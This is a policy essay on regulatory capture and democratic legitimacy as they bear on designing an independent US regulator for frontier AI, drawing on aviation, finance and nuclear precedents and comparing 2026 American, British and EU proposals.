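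The main problem in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX was that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacked information. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to certify much of the work on its behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. New software on the aircraft could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made this software about four times as powerful during testing, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf reported possible undue pressure.

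The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018, killed 189 people. The FAA's analysts then estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials let it keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and a second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, including in a law that President Trump signed 24 days before the first crash. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who acts for it, and allowed fines for managers who put pressure on them.

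Politicians or ministers were in charge of all three bodies, so the cases are evidence about conflicting duties and reliance on companies, not evidence that insulating agencies from elections fails. If anything, elected politicians made two of them worse.

### How the same routes apply to frontier AI

Pay is the most obvious difficulty. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer, while the standard federal pay scale stops at about $200,000. An engineer who spent four years at a regulator on that scale would give up about $3.2 million, which could be a reason to favour companies that might later hire them at a higher salary.

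Outside examiners also depend on the companies for access to their models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that each company decides release by release whether to grant access, and requires examiners to sign non-disclosure agreements. An examiner who publishes an unwelcome finding may be refused access to the next model. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

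Examiners also share an outlook with the people they examine, because many of them trained or worked together. That need not make examiners lenient, since some of the people most worried about AI catastrophe work for the developers. But experts move easily between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who studied how regulators resist industry for Moss and Carpenter's volume, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

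The older kind of capture that Stigler described could also happen in frontier AI. Callander expects the first successful companies to lobby for standards that suit their own technology, so that later entrants have to copy them. Thomas proposes initially regulating developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and letting a government agency, not the industry, revise that threshold. If the industry revised it, the companies it covered would have a reason to set it so that rivals had to bear the costs without a vote on the rules.

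### Who pays the examiner

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors generally paid for the ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's had been giving lower ratings than Moody's, but the gap disappeared after it too began to charge the companies. Its ratings rose most where it could expect larger fees.

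Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers could take their business to whichever credit rating agency gave the better rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Other things also went wrong, such as models that assumed house prices would not fall across the whole country. AI companies that hire their own auditors would likewise be able to choose whichever auditor gave the better assessment.

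The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Firms must join it and pay its fees, so they cannot shop around for a more lenient regulator, which avoids part of the problem of capture. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Nguyen and colleagues note a persistent worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board moves away from public priorities.

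FINRA's record is mixed. Its own 2009 review found that between 2003 and 2005 it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multi-billion-dollar fraud and had failed to act on them properly. It also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, but so did the SEC, a government agency, despite repeated complaints.

Several AI companies and US officials favour a body like FINRA for frontier AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If five companies funded the body equally, any one of them could threaten a fifth of its budget by refusing to pay. They could also coordinate more easily than 3,000 brokerage firms, although rivalry might lead some to report the others.

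### How well the defences work

Assigning auditors to firms, instead of letting firms choose them, is the defence with the best evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in a randomised experiment with several hundred factories. In the test group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

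The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assignment alone would do. Repeating a measurement is also easier for smoke than for AI, where examiners have no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. Still, the experiment supports a panel of experts' 2026 recommendation to California's governor that state officials consider assigning auditors to AI companies. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those who are not independent enough.

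The case for public funding as a defence against capture is weaker, as the threats to Levitt's budget suggest. Fees can be worse if companies can choose their regulator. Two federal agencies funded by fees, one for banks and one for savings institutions, competed for companies to regulate by overriding state consumer-protection laws. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the savings regulator in 2007, a year before it had to sell itself to a rival. The most important safeguard seems to be funding that nobody can withhold or take elsewhere.

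Thomas proposes a compulsory levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set in the statute. On $100 billion of computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, which would cover only the pay of a hundred engineers at $1 million each. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and have bodies without industry funding define "safe" and "tested", though industry could still pay for shared testing equipment.

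Regulators need guaranteed access to information, but they also need to understand it. The FAA lacked information that Boeing had, while an inspector at Davis-Besse had access to the evidence and did not understand it. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. They also warn that a body with early access to every company's models would attract spies.

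The evidence on later employment is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who left for private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill, though there were some signs of leniency in a subgroup. A ban on such moves would therefore prevent some favours but might also remove a reason to work hard. It would also deter applicants, since an engineer barred from the industry for a year after leaving would lose about $1 million unless the regulator paid for the waiting period.

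A regulator may be harder to capture if its jobs are good enough to keep skilled staff. Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, and found that the health agencies were more independent of industry partly because they had built up scientific expertise of their own. Good careers inside a regulator would also reduce its need to borrow staff from the companies it oversees. Rotating inspectors between companies, as bank supervisors do, limits their friendships with company staff, but the regulator loses some of what each inspector has learned.

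A public advocate is an official who argues for people who have no other voice in an agency's decisions. Many American states have one for electricity customers. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators in those states allowed electricity companies lower profits, though states that wanted cheap power may have been more likely to create advocates. Daniel Schwarcz, in Moss and Carpenter's volume, found that consumer representatives do best when they have expertise, public legitimacy and a single clear purpose.

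Electricity customers get a monthly bill, so they can tell whether their advocate is helping, but an advocate for people who might die in an AI catastrophe would have no such clients to complain if the post stayed empty. The nearest precedent is probably Israel's commissioner for future generations, whom the Knesset never replaced.

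## Whether unelected officials may decide about catastrophic risk

Even if neither companies nor politicians could influence an agency, critics would still object that it has no right to make some of its decisions. How much risk to accept, who should bear it and what to give up for safety are questions of value. Knowing more than voters about reactors or AI models doesn't make an official a better judge of what voters should want, and voters can't vote out an official whose answers they dislike.

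A hazard that kills 100 people every year and one with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million both kill 100 people a year on average. Some people would spend more on preventing the second, because a country might never recover from losing a million people at once. Others would treat the two alike. Engineers can estimate the figures, but no measurement shows which view is right.

The same problem arises with AI. Suppose that releasing a model a year early would save 20,000 lives through faster medical research, but might kill all 8 billion people alive. If every life counts equally, the release saves more lives on average than it takes as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 in 400,000. A voter who gave extra weight to human survival would set a lower limit. The chance of disaster is a question of fact, but nobody can measure it, so an official's temperament may affect the estimate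 too.

### Breyer's corps of experts and its critics

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge, made a well-known case for giving decisions about risk to experts. One of his examples came from a lawsuit over a New Hampshire waste dump that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Another $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played. If the government could save a life elsewhere for $1 million, the same money would have saved nine people.

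Breyer thought such waste persisted because the public fears the wrong hazards, Congress responds to those fears with rigid laws, and scientists cannot say exactly how dangerous small exposures are. In one comparison, the public ranked industrial water pollution as a serious danger and largely ignored radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Government experts ranked radon as the greater danger.

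Breyer's remedy was a small corps of career officials who would compare risks across the whole government and move money to where it would save the most lives. Joshua Stein, a New York lawyer who reviewed the book, described an elite corps of respected officials and noted that Breyer wanted officials to have more discretion. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the corps would be in the White House office that reviews draft regulations. Because that office answers to the president, the corps would have to rely on its prestige for protection.

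Cass Sunstein, a law professor, made a similar case in *Laws of Fear* (2005). According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), he blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and wanted to give more power to insulated agencies whose staff would reason slowly and deliberately.

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) replied that much of what Sunstein called error comes from cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's picture of a good society. For example, people who admire private enterprise tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, while people who resent large companies tend to believe it is. Experts who set public fears aside may correct a mistake, but they also remove people's values from the law. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006), a rejoinder to Sunstein, added that such worldviews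 affect experts' assessments too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's assessments.

A person's worldview can explain why they believe a dike is safe, but it doesn't make the dike safer. The argument therefore supports letting voters decide how much flooding to tolerate, not how likely a flood is. However, people's values also influence their estimates of that likelihood. In *Regulating Risks*, a review of Breyer's book, Pollak (1995) doubted that even the supposedly scientific part of risk regulation is scientific.

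Careful reasoning may not remove the influence of politics. Kahan and other researchers showed about 1,100 Americans a table of figures that described either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately. When the same figures concerned guns, they did well mainly if the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people disagreed most. Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, but the study is still a reason to doubt that clever officials would agree about a risk once it became a political issue.

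Kahan and colleagues also suggested that the best defence of Sunstein's plan might be that the law avoids taking sides between rival ways of life if experts discuss risks only in terms of costs and lives. That could make politics calmer, but only if voters accept that the officials are neutral.

### When experts worry more than the public

Breyer mainly complained that governments spend too much on small risks. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that rare catastrophes produce the opposite pattern, in which experts worry more than the public does. People judge dangers partly by how easily they can remember examples, and nobody remembers a catastrophe that has never happened. Sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Fear of punishment also fails to deter people from causing a disaster that would leave no court to punish them.

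Societies can learn to look after shared resources such as fishing grounds, because they see stocks fall and can change the rules before the fish are gone. Some catastrophes may do so much damage the first time that societies cannot learn from them. Wiener considers this a better argument for acting early than scientific uncertainty, which alone would justify precautions against almost anything.

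This gives experts a strong claim to raise the alarm and be heard, but no claim to decide what the public must give up. American opinion on AI does not fit the pattern well either, since most voters in 2026 already wanted stricter rules than the president did. Wiener also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can cause another. An agency responsible only for preventing AI disasters would have no reason to count deaths in a pandemic that a blocked model might have helped stop, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had little reason to count deaths from coal.

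### What the need for commitment can justify

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone defends independent regulators without claiming that experts are wiser than voters. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) argues that the need for commitment best explains why politicians hand decisions to regulators, since elected governments cannot bind their successors. The need for expertise cannot explain it, he argues, because politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts to advise them whenever they need to.

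Majone argues that politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy. The agency has to earn its own legitimacy by giving reasons for its decisions, holding public hearings, accepting court review and showing results in a narrow field. He therefore recommends making agencies more accountable rather than less independent.

An agency that works to prevent catastrophes can earn some legitimacy through fair procedure, because a court can check whether it gave reasons, followed its procedures and treated similar companies alike. Earning legitimacy through results is harder, because catastrophes are rare and years without one are only weak evidence that the agency is effective.

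Majone also thinks that only elected politicians should choose between competing values when a decision has large side effects, such as job losses from an environmental rule or a merger decision's effect on a whole industry. An order to stop an AI model would often have large side effects on jobs, medicine and defence. His argument therefore gives more support to an independent agency that enforces a settled safety policy than to one that decides what the policy should be.

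### Tucker's tests and a power to block AI models

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, turned this sort of reasoning into a list of seven conditions in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, an economists' review in Money and Banking, reprints the list and describes the conditions as both necessary and sufficient for insulating an agency from day-to-day politics. Wide public debate must come before an agency is insulated. Like Majone, Tucker denies that a need for expertise is enough to justify insulation.

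The table applies the conditions to a hypothetical agency that could stop a company from releasing a frontier model until it was satisfied that the model was safe. The judgements in the table are not Tucker's.

| Tucker's condition | Agency that can block AI models |
|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Partly met |
| Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Cost is major, stability is unproven |
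| Governments have trouble committing to a settled policy | Met |
| The instruments should work, and outside experts can judge them | Not met |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Not met unless the legislature makes them first |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | Doubtful |
| Officials can earn enough esteem to keep them loyal to the goal | Doubtful |

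Congress could set a maximum yearly chance of an AI disaster, but Tucker wants legislators to be able to monitor the agency's objective, and they could not monitor a probability. They could monitor a narrower goal, such as ensuring that no company releases a model before the model has passed listed tests and been secured against theft.

Applied strictly, this condition would also count against work that independent agencies already do. The Money and Banking review notes that the law does not quantify the Federal Reserve's goal of preventing financial crises. Tucker suggests setting a limit on how often a severe crisis should be expected. The reviewers still find the case for the Federal Reserve's independence compelling, because politicians are tempted to let booms continue.

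Mass death is plainly a major social cost, but it is less clear that public preferences about frontier AI are stable. The technology is only a few years old, whereas most people have disliked high inflation for generations.

**Commitment.** The agency meets this condition most clearly. A government that had promised to block dangerous models would find it hard to do so once a company had built one, hired thousands of people to sell it and pointed to a rival's similar model. A company that expected the government to back down would have less reason to spend money on safety beforehand.

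The power to block a release does not let an agency stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, recall a model whose weights are already public, or bind developers abroad. Tests may also miss abilities that a model shows only later. There are plenty of outside experts, but they disagree about how large the danger is, and many of the best informed work for AI companies.

A blocked release would hurt investors and possibly patients, and could leave the market to whichever rival the agency had already approved. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), another review of the book, argues that when Congress gives an agency conflicting goals, it only moves the conflict elsewhere and damages the legitimacy of better-justified delegations. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker criticises the Consumer Financial Protection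 Bureau on similar grounds, saying its goals are too vague and its sole policymaker too powerful. He also thinks independent agencies should not be able to impose ruinous fines. An indefinite ban could be just as ruinous for a small company with one product.

An agency's evidence for blocking an AI model might include trade secrets or instructions for making a weapon. A legislative committee could examine that evidence in private, as committees do when they oversee intelligence agencies, but voters would learn little. The US Congress would also have to rebuild its own expertise, because it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

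**Esteem.** Central bankers gain a reputation when inflation stays low. Officials who prevented an AI catastrophe would have no visible result to show, and the company they had blocked, which would employ many of their professional peers, would complain loudly. Air accident investigators are widely respected for their work on rare disasters, but they study crashes that everyone knows happened.

Since Tucker requires all seven conditions, the agency should not have full independence over the decision to block a model. It could have much more independence in running tests, inspecting security and certifying that a model meets standards the legislature has approved. Elected politicians would then have to decide the cases the standards do not settle.

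Tucker argues for applying the strictest tests where the stakes are highest, because an agency without public acceptance will not last, and a safety agency that voters abolish after five years no longer protects anyone. Some political scientists go further and argue that independent bodies strengthen populists. Voigt reviews the evidence for that claim in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* and argues for distinguishing between kinds of independent body before judging them.

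### Speaking for people who cannot vote yet

A catastrophe would harm future citizens as well as today's voters. Future citizens will have to live under laws they had no part in making, and the political philosopher Dennis Thompson calls democracy's bias against them presentism. *Representing Future Generations* (Thompson, 2010) considers proposals to reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future citizens. Under one scheme, every citizen would cast a second vote for special members who could delay legislation. But future citizens could not vote those members out, and reserving an arbitrary number of seats would violate the principle of equal representation.

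It is also unclear whom such members would represent, because a policy that changes where people work and when they have children also changes which children they have. After a century, an energy policy that used up scarce resources might have led to an entirely different population. Nobody in it could complain of being worse off, since without the policy they would never have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) reports that most philosophers probably think it can be overcome, for example by giving rights to future people as a class instead of as individuals.

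Thompson avoids the puzzle by treating people alive today as trustees of the democratic process. They must leave future people able to decide for themselves, which doesn't require guessing what those people will want. He adapts John Locke's principle that people may take common land if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In its less demanding form, Thompson's principle requires each generation to leave the next at least as much capacity for self-government as it has.

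Thompson suggests trustees with limited powers, partly inspired by the tribunes who defended ordinary citizens in the Roman Republic. The trustees could temporarily halt a law that seriously damaged future democratic capacity, but only an independent court could uphold the challenge. They could also require governments to publish justifications for any such damage. Thompson calls these ideas speculative and expects trustees to have too little power more often than too much.

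The principle does not cover every catastrophe. A trustee could object if a government postponed elections or let one company control the information that voters receive. But an ordinary flood would usually leave democracy intact, so a trustee could not use the principle to insist on a higher dike.

### Extinction and the case for emergency powers

Extinction looks like the strongest case for trusteeship. People who lose a vote can normally accept the result because they may win the next one, and a later majority can repeal a bad law. Neither would be possible after extinction. On this view, a majority has no more right to risk extinction than to abolish elections.

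Thompson's principle does not quite support that conclusion. It assumes that there will be a future state whose citizens deserve a voice in its laws. If nobody is born, no one lives under a law without having had a say. Explaining why extinction would be bad requires claiming either that a future full of people has value in itself or that the deaths of people now alive are reason enough. Philosophers disagree about the first claim, but almost everyone accepts the second. More than 2 billion people alive today are children who cannot vote, so a legislature that ignores the risk is ignoring people who already exist.

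Counting future lives makes the argument much more powerful, but also more dangerous. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, an emergency measure that would kill a million people is expected to save more lives than it takes if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If 10 quadrillion possible future people count too, the threshold falls to 1 in 10 billion, a change that nobody could distinguish from zero. A government that reasoned this way could defend censorship, detention or war by claiming a tiny reduction in risk.

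Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) makes a version of this objection to the philosopher Toby Ord, who wants humanity to reach a state in which the risk of extinction stays low. The foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, calls his probabilities specious and complains that his plan would give more money and power to governments and international agencies. Ord could be right about the danger even if his figures are unreliable, but figures that nobody can check are a poor basis for taking away people's rights.

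Thompson sees some value in presentism because democracies are less willing than other governments to sacrifice living people when zealots promise great benefits to future humanity. His trusteeship principle also limits emergency powers, because a permanent emergency regime would leave future citizens unable to govern themselves. Anyone who uses the principle to justify measures against extinction must therefore show that the public could later reverse them.

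Under Tucker's rules for disasters, officials should consult elected representatives before using a power in a way that legislators never imagined, and only elected politicians should extend the agency's powers. There must also be a formal, public decision on whether the agency remains independent during the emergency. These rules stop officials from expanding their own powers based on their own forecast, but they don't prevent a frightened legislature from granting too much power.

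### Letting the legislature set the limit

As a compromise, elected politicians can decide how much risk is acceptable, and the agency can work out which activities exceed that limit. Dutch flood law does this for dikes. The division answers much of the objection that unelected officials should not make value judgments, provided politicians are willing to set a number. Congress set no limit for nuclear power and left the choice to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Vagueness appeals to legislators because voters may punish them for stating how many deaths are tolerable.

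Even an exact limit leaves the agency considerable discretion when experts disagree, because the seemingly technical choice of how to combine their estimates can decide the case. Suppose the law bans models that carry more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, and three experts put a model's chance at 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million. If the agency averages the estimates, it gets about 1 in 30,000 and blocks the model. If it uses the middle estimate, 1 in a million, it approves the model.

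A legislature could specify how to combine estimates and who bears the burden of proof when there is little evidence. It could also write conditions that inspectors can observe, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives usable help with making a pathogen, but it would have to revise the law often as models changed. This compromise therefore works less well for AI than for dikes, although it makes the important assumptions public.

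### Overriding the agency in public

Majone writes that overriding an agency "should be neither too easy nor too difficult". An agency cannot commit a government to a policy if ministers can freely reverse its decisions, but voters lose control if ministers can hardly ever do so. He thought the European Central Bank, which is protected by treaty, came close to being too difficult to override.

His example of a good balance is the German Cartel Office, which can prohibit mergers. A company may ask the economics minister to permit a prohibited merger on the ground that it benefits the economy as a whole. The minister must first obtain the opinion of the Monopolies Commission, another independent body, and weigh the merger's benefits against the office's findings. Ministers have granted only about ten such permissions since the 1970s.

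The procedure does not stop a determined minister from allowing a merger. In 1989 a minister allowed Daimler-Benz to buy the aerospace company MBB despite the office's refusal. In 2016 another minister allowed the supermarket chain Edeka to buy a competitor, against the advice of both bodies. The chair of the Monopolies Commission resigned in protest. A court then suspended the permission, partly because the minister had held talks that did not appear in the official file.

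Private pressure is harder to challenge than a formal override. Majone reports that the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority resigned, allegedly because a minister had opposed strict pollution limits for a textile firm near the minister's constituency. After *Slaughter*, an American president could put similar pressure on most regulators by threatening to dismiss their leaders. A formal override works best where politicians cannot interfere privately.

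For AI, the timing of an override also matters, because a release may be irreversible. A law could let ministers order extra caution immediately, but delay any order to release a blocked model for thirty days while the legislature read the reasons for it. A company might lose business during the delay, but the final decision would still belong to people whom voters can remove.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date can badly damage an agency meant to last, as it did the Second Bank of the United States. If an agency needed renewal every five years and had a 90% chance each time, it would have only a 39% chance of lasting 50 years. Some of the votes would probably fall when few people were thinking about disasters.

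Expiry dates suit emergency powers better, though their record is mixed. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave several new surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. It made most of them permanent in 2006, and the rest did not lapse until 2020. The House of Commons had to vote every six months on Britain's main emergency law for the Covid-19 pandemic. In September 2020 members voted by 330 to 24 to keep it, but its temporary powers ended on schedule in 2022. People who are still afraid tend to renew a power, so an expiry date restrains a government mainly after the fear has passed.

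A legislature could therefore make an AI agency and its basic rules permanent but put an expiry date on unusual powers, such as an order to halt all training above a certain size. Individual orders could expire too. A ban on one model could end after ninety days unless the agency renewed it with fresh reasons, so that the company would not face an indefinite ban based on old evidence. But the ban might then end because the agency was short of staff, even though the model was still unsafe.

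### Asking a sample of citizens

Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen largely by lot study a question for months, offer another way to set the limit. Thompson argues that expert commissioners neither answer to future citizens nor resemble them, while assembly members at least resemble them more. He was impressed by the assembly that British Columbia set up in 2004 to consider a new voting system. He reports that nearly all its members became competent in a technical subject and looked beyond local concerns.

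About 58% of the province's voters then supported the assembly's proposal in a 2005 referendum, short of the 60% it needed. In a second referendum four years later, only 39% did. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on most abortions, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. In France, 150 citizens drew up climate proposals that President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them.

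An assembly of 160 people could not check an AI company's safety tests, and should not have to, but it could consider how much delay in medical progress to accept for a given reduction in the chance of catastrophe, or whether the company or the agency should bear the burden of proof. Experts have no special authority on these questions, and legislators may prefer to stay vague about them.

A citizens' assembly also has weaknesses. People willing to give up many weekends are not typical of the public, even if the organisers balance them by age, sex and region. The experts who brief them can influence the result, and for AI those experts would disagree. Voters cannot remove the members, just as they cannot remove agency officials, so the assembly's recommendation would still need the approval of a legislature or a referendum.

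## Proposals for an independent AI regulator

The United States already has an office that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but almost nothing protects it from the administration in power. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice.

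### A testing centre without protection

CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. At Thomas's figure of $1 million per good AI engineer, that would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) compares CAISI's budget with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs, though that agency has far more products to review.

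In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its findings about the safety of particular AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the president's science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. All these sources were anonymous. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and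 some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

Even if it does, the centre would find it harder than Britain's Climate Change Committee to embarrass the government, because it has no legal duty to report every year. The administration could let it stop reporting without changing any law. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it answers directly to him and his chief of staff. One of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which was independent until *Slaughter*.

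Even without a regulator, the government has already held back AI models. In June 2026 it used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled them. OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. According to a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal, both companies considered the moves excessive. Thomas writes that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. An administration that improvises in this way can change how strict it is from one month to the next, regardless of the risk.

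A bill to put the testing centre into law cleared the House science committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It would require the Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, to appoint a qualified director within three months (House Science Committee, 2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but probably no harder to control, because an official who appoints someone can usually dismiss them too.

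### The British and European bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but no firmer legal footing. Ministers created it in 2023 inside a government department, without an act of Parliament, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a general way around the model's safeguards and published the result. But the institute cannot order a company to do anything, and ministers could close it by withdrawing its funding, as they did with the Sustainable Development Commission.

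The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and make a company restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and the Commission uses them through the AI Office, one of its own departments.

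EU law protects the AI Act's rules better than it protects the officials who enforce them. To weaken the Act, the Commission would have to propose a change, and the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, would have to agree. The head of the AI Office, however, is a Commission official with no special protection. The Commission also wants to build up a European AI industry, so the office could face the same conflict as the American offshore drilling agency. But EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and no national election can remove them.

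### Seven American designs

None of the American proposals for a new regulator had become law by the start of December 2026. They range from a professor's list of notes to a 74-page bill.

Cass Sunstein, who once argued for insulated agencies to manage risk, proposes a five-member commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). It could demand reports from companies, fine them and issue emergency orders, and it might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. He would like the commission to be independent but thinks Congress probably cannot make it so.

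Representative Ro Khanna called in September for an AI agency similar to those for nuclear energy and airplanes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. He was still planning a bill in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Kornbluh reports that Adam Hamilton, who takes a Senate seat for Kansas in January, has also proposed an agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

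Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA, the private regulator of brokerage firms. Industry would fund it, and independent technical experts would sit on its board. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a similar plan. Under the July version, the new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but by September, according to Gadinis, it would report to a Treasury official. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be running before the end of the year, but at the end of November Kornbluh described federal testing as still voluntary.

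The most detailed bill is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules and license private verifiers to inspect the largest developers. A separate section would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

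The bill went to two House committees and had eleven co-sponsors by mid-November, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but that no new text had appeared by late November. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

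Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issues safety rules. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed a framework that builds on the bill and includes an independent safety agency.

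Senator Mark Kelly's framework would rely on existing agencies rather than create a new one. Technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires, much as health officials do for laboratories that handle germs. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let only a federal court in Washington halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes the draft, based on a Politico report. Anthropic says the bill reflects proposals it has promoted since June.

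The table compares the seven designs. Where a proposal leaves a point open, the entry gives the likeliest arrangement and marks it as such.

| Design | Who can dismiss the head | Who pays | What it may stop | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | The president, unless courts allow protection | Perhaps AI companies | Imminent or catastrophic threats | Releases go ahead, unless Congress requires licences |
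| Nuclear-style agency | The president | Undecided (the nuclear regulator charges fees) | Unlicensed models, if Congress copies nuclear licensing | Unlicensed models stay off the market, on the same assumption |
| FINRA-style body | Its own board removes members, in Thomas's version | Industry | Models that fail its tests | The government supervisor can write the rules |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss | Probably Congress; developers hire the verifiers | Development, release or internal use, if the risk is imminent | Releases go ahead |
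| Sanders–Casar department | The president | Probably Congress | All advanced development at first, later unapproved releases | The pause continues |
| Kelly's framework | The president, for the agencies involved | Probably existing budgets | Nothing directly; it sets required safeguards | The six-month deadline passes |
| Anthropic's draft | The president, for the Commerce Secretary | Perhaps AI companies, for the evaluators | Release or operation, through a court | Releases go ahead |

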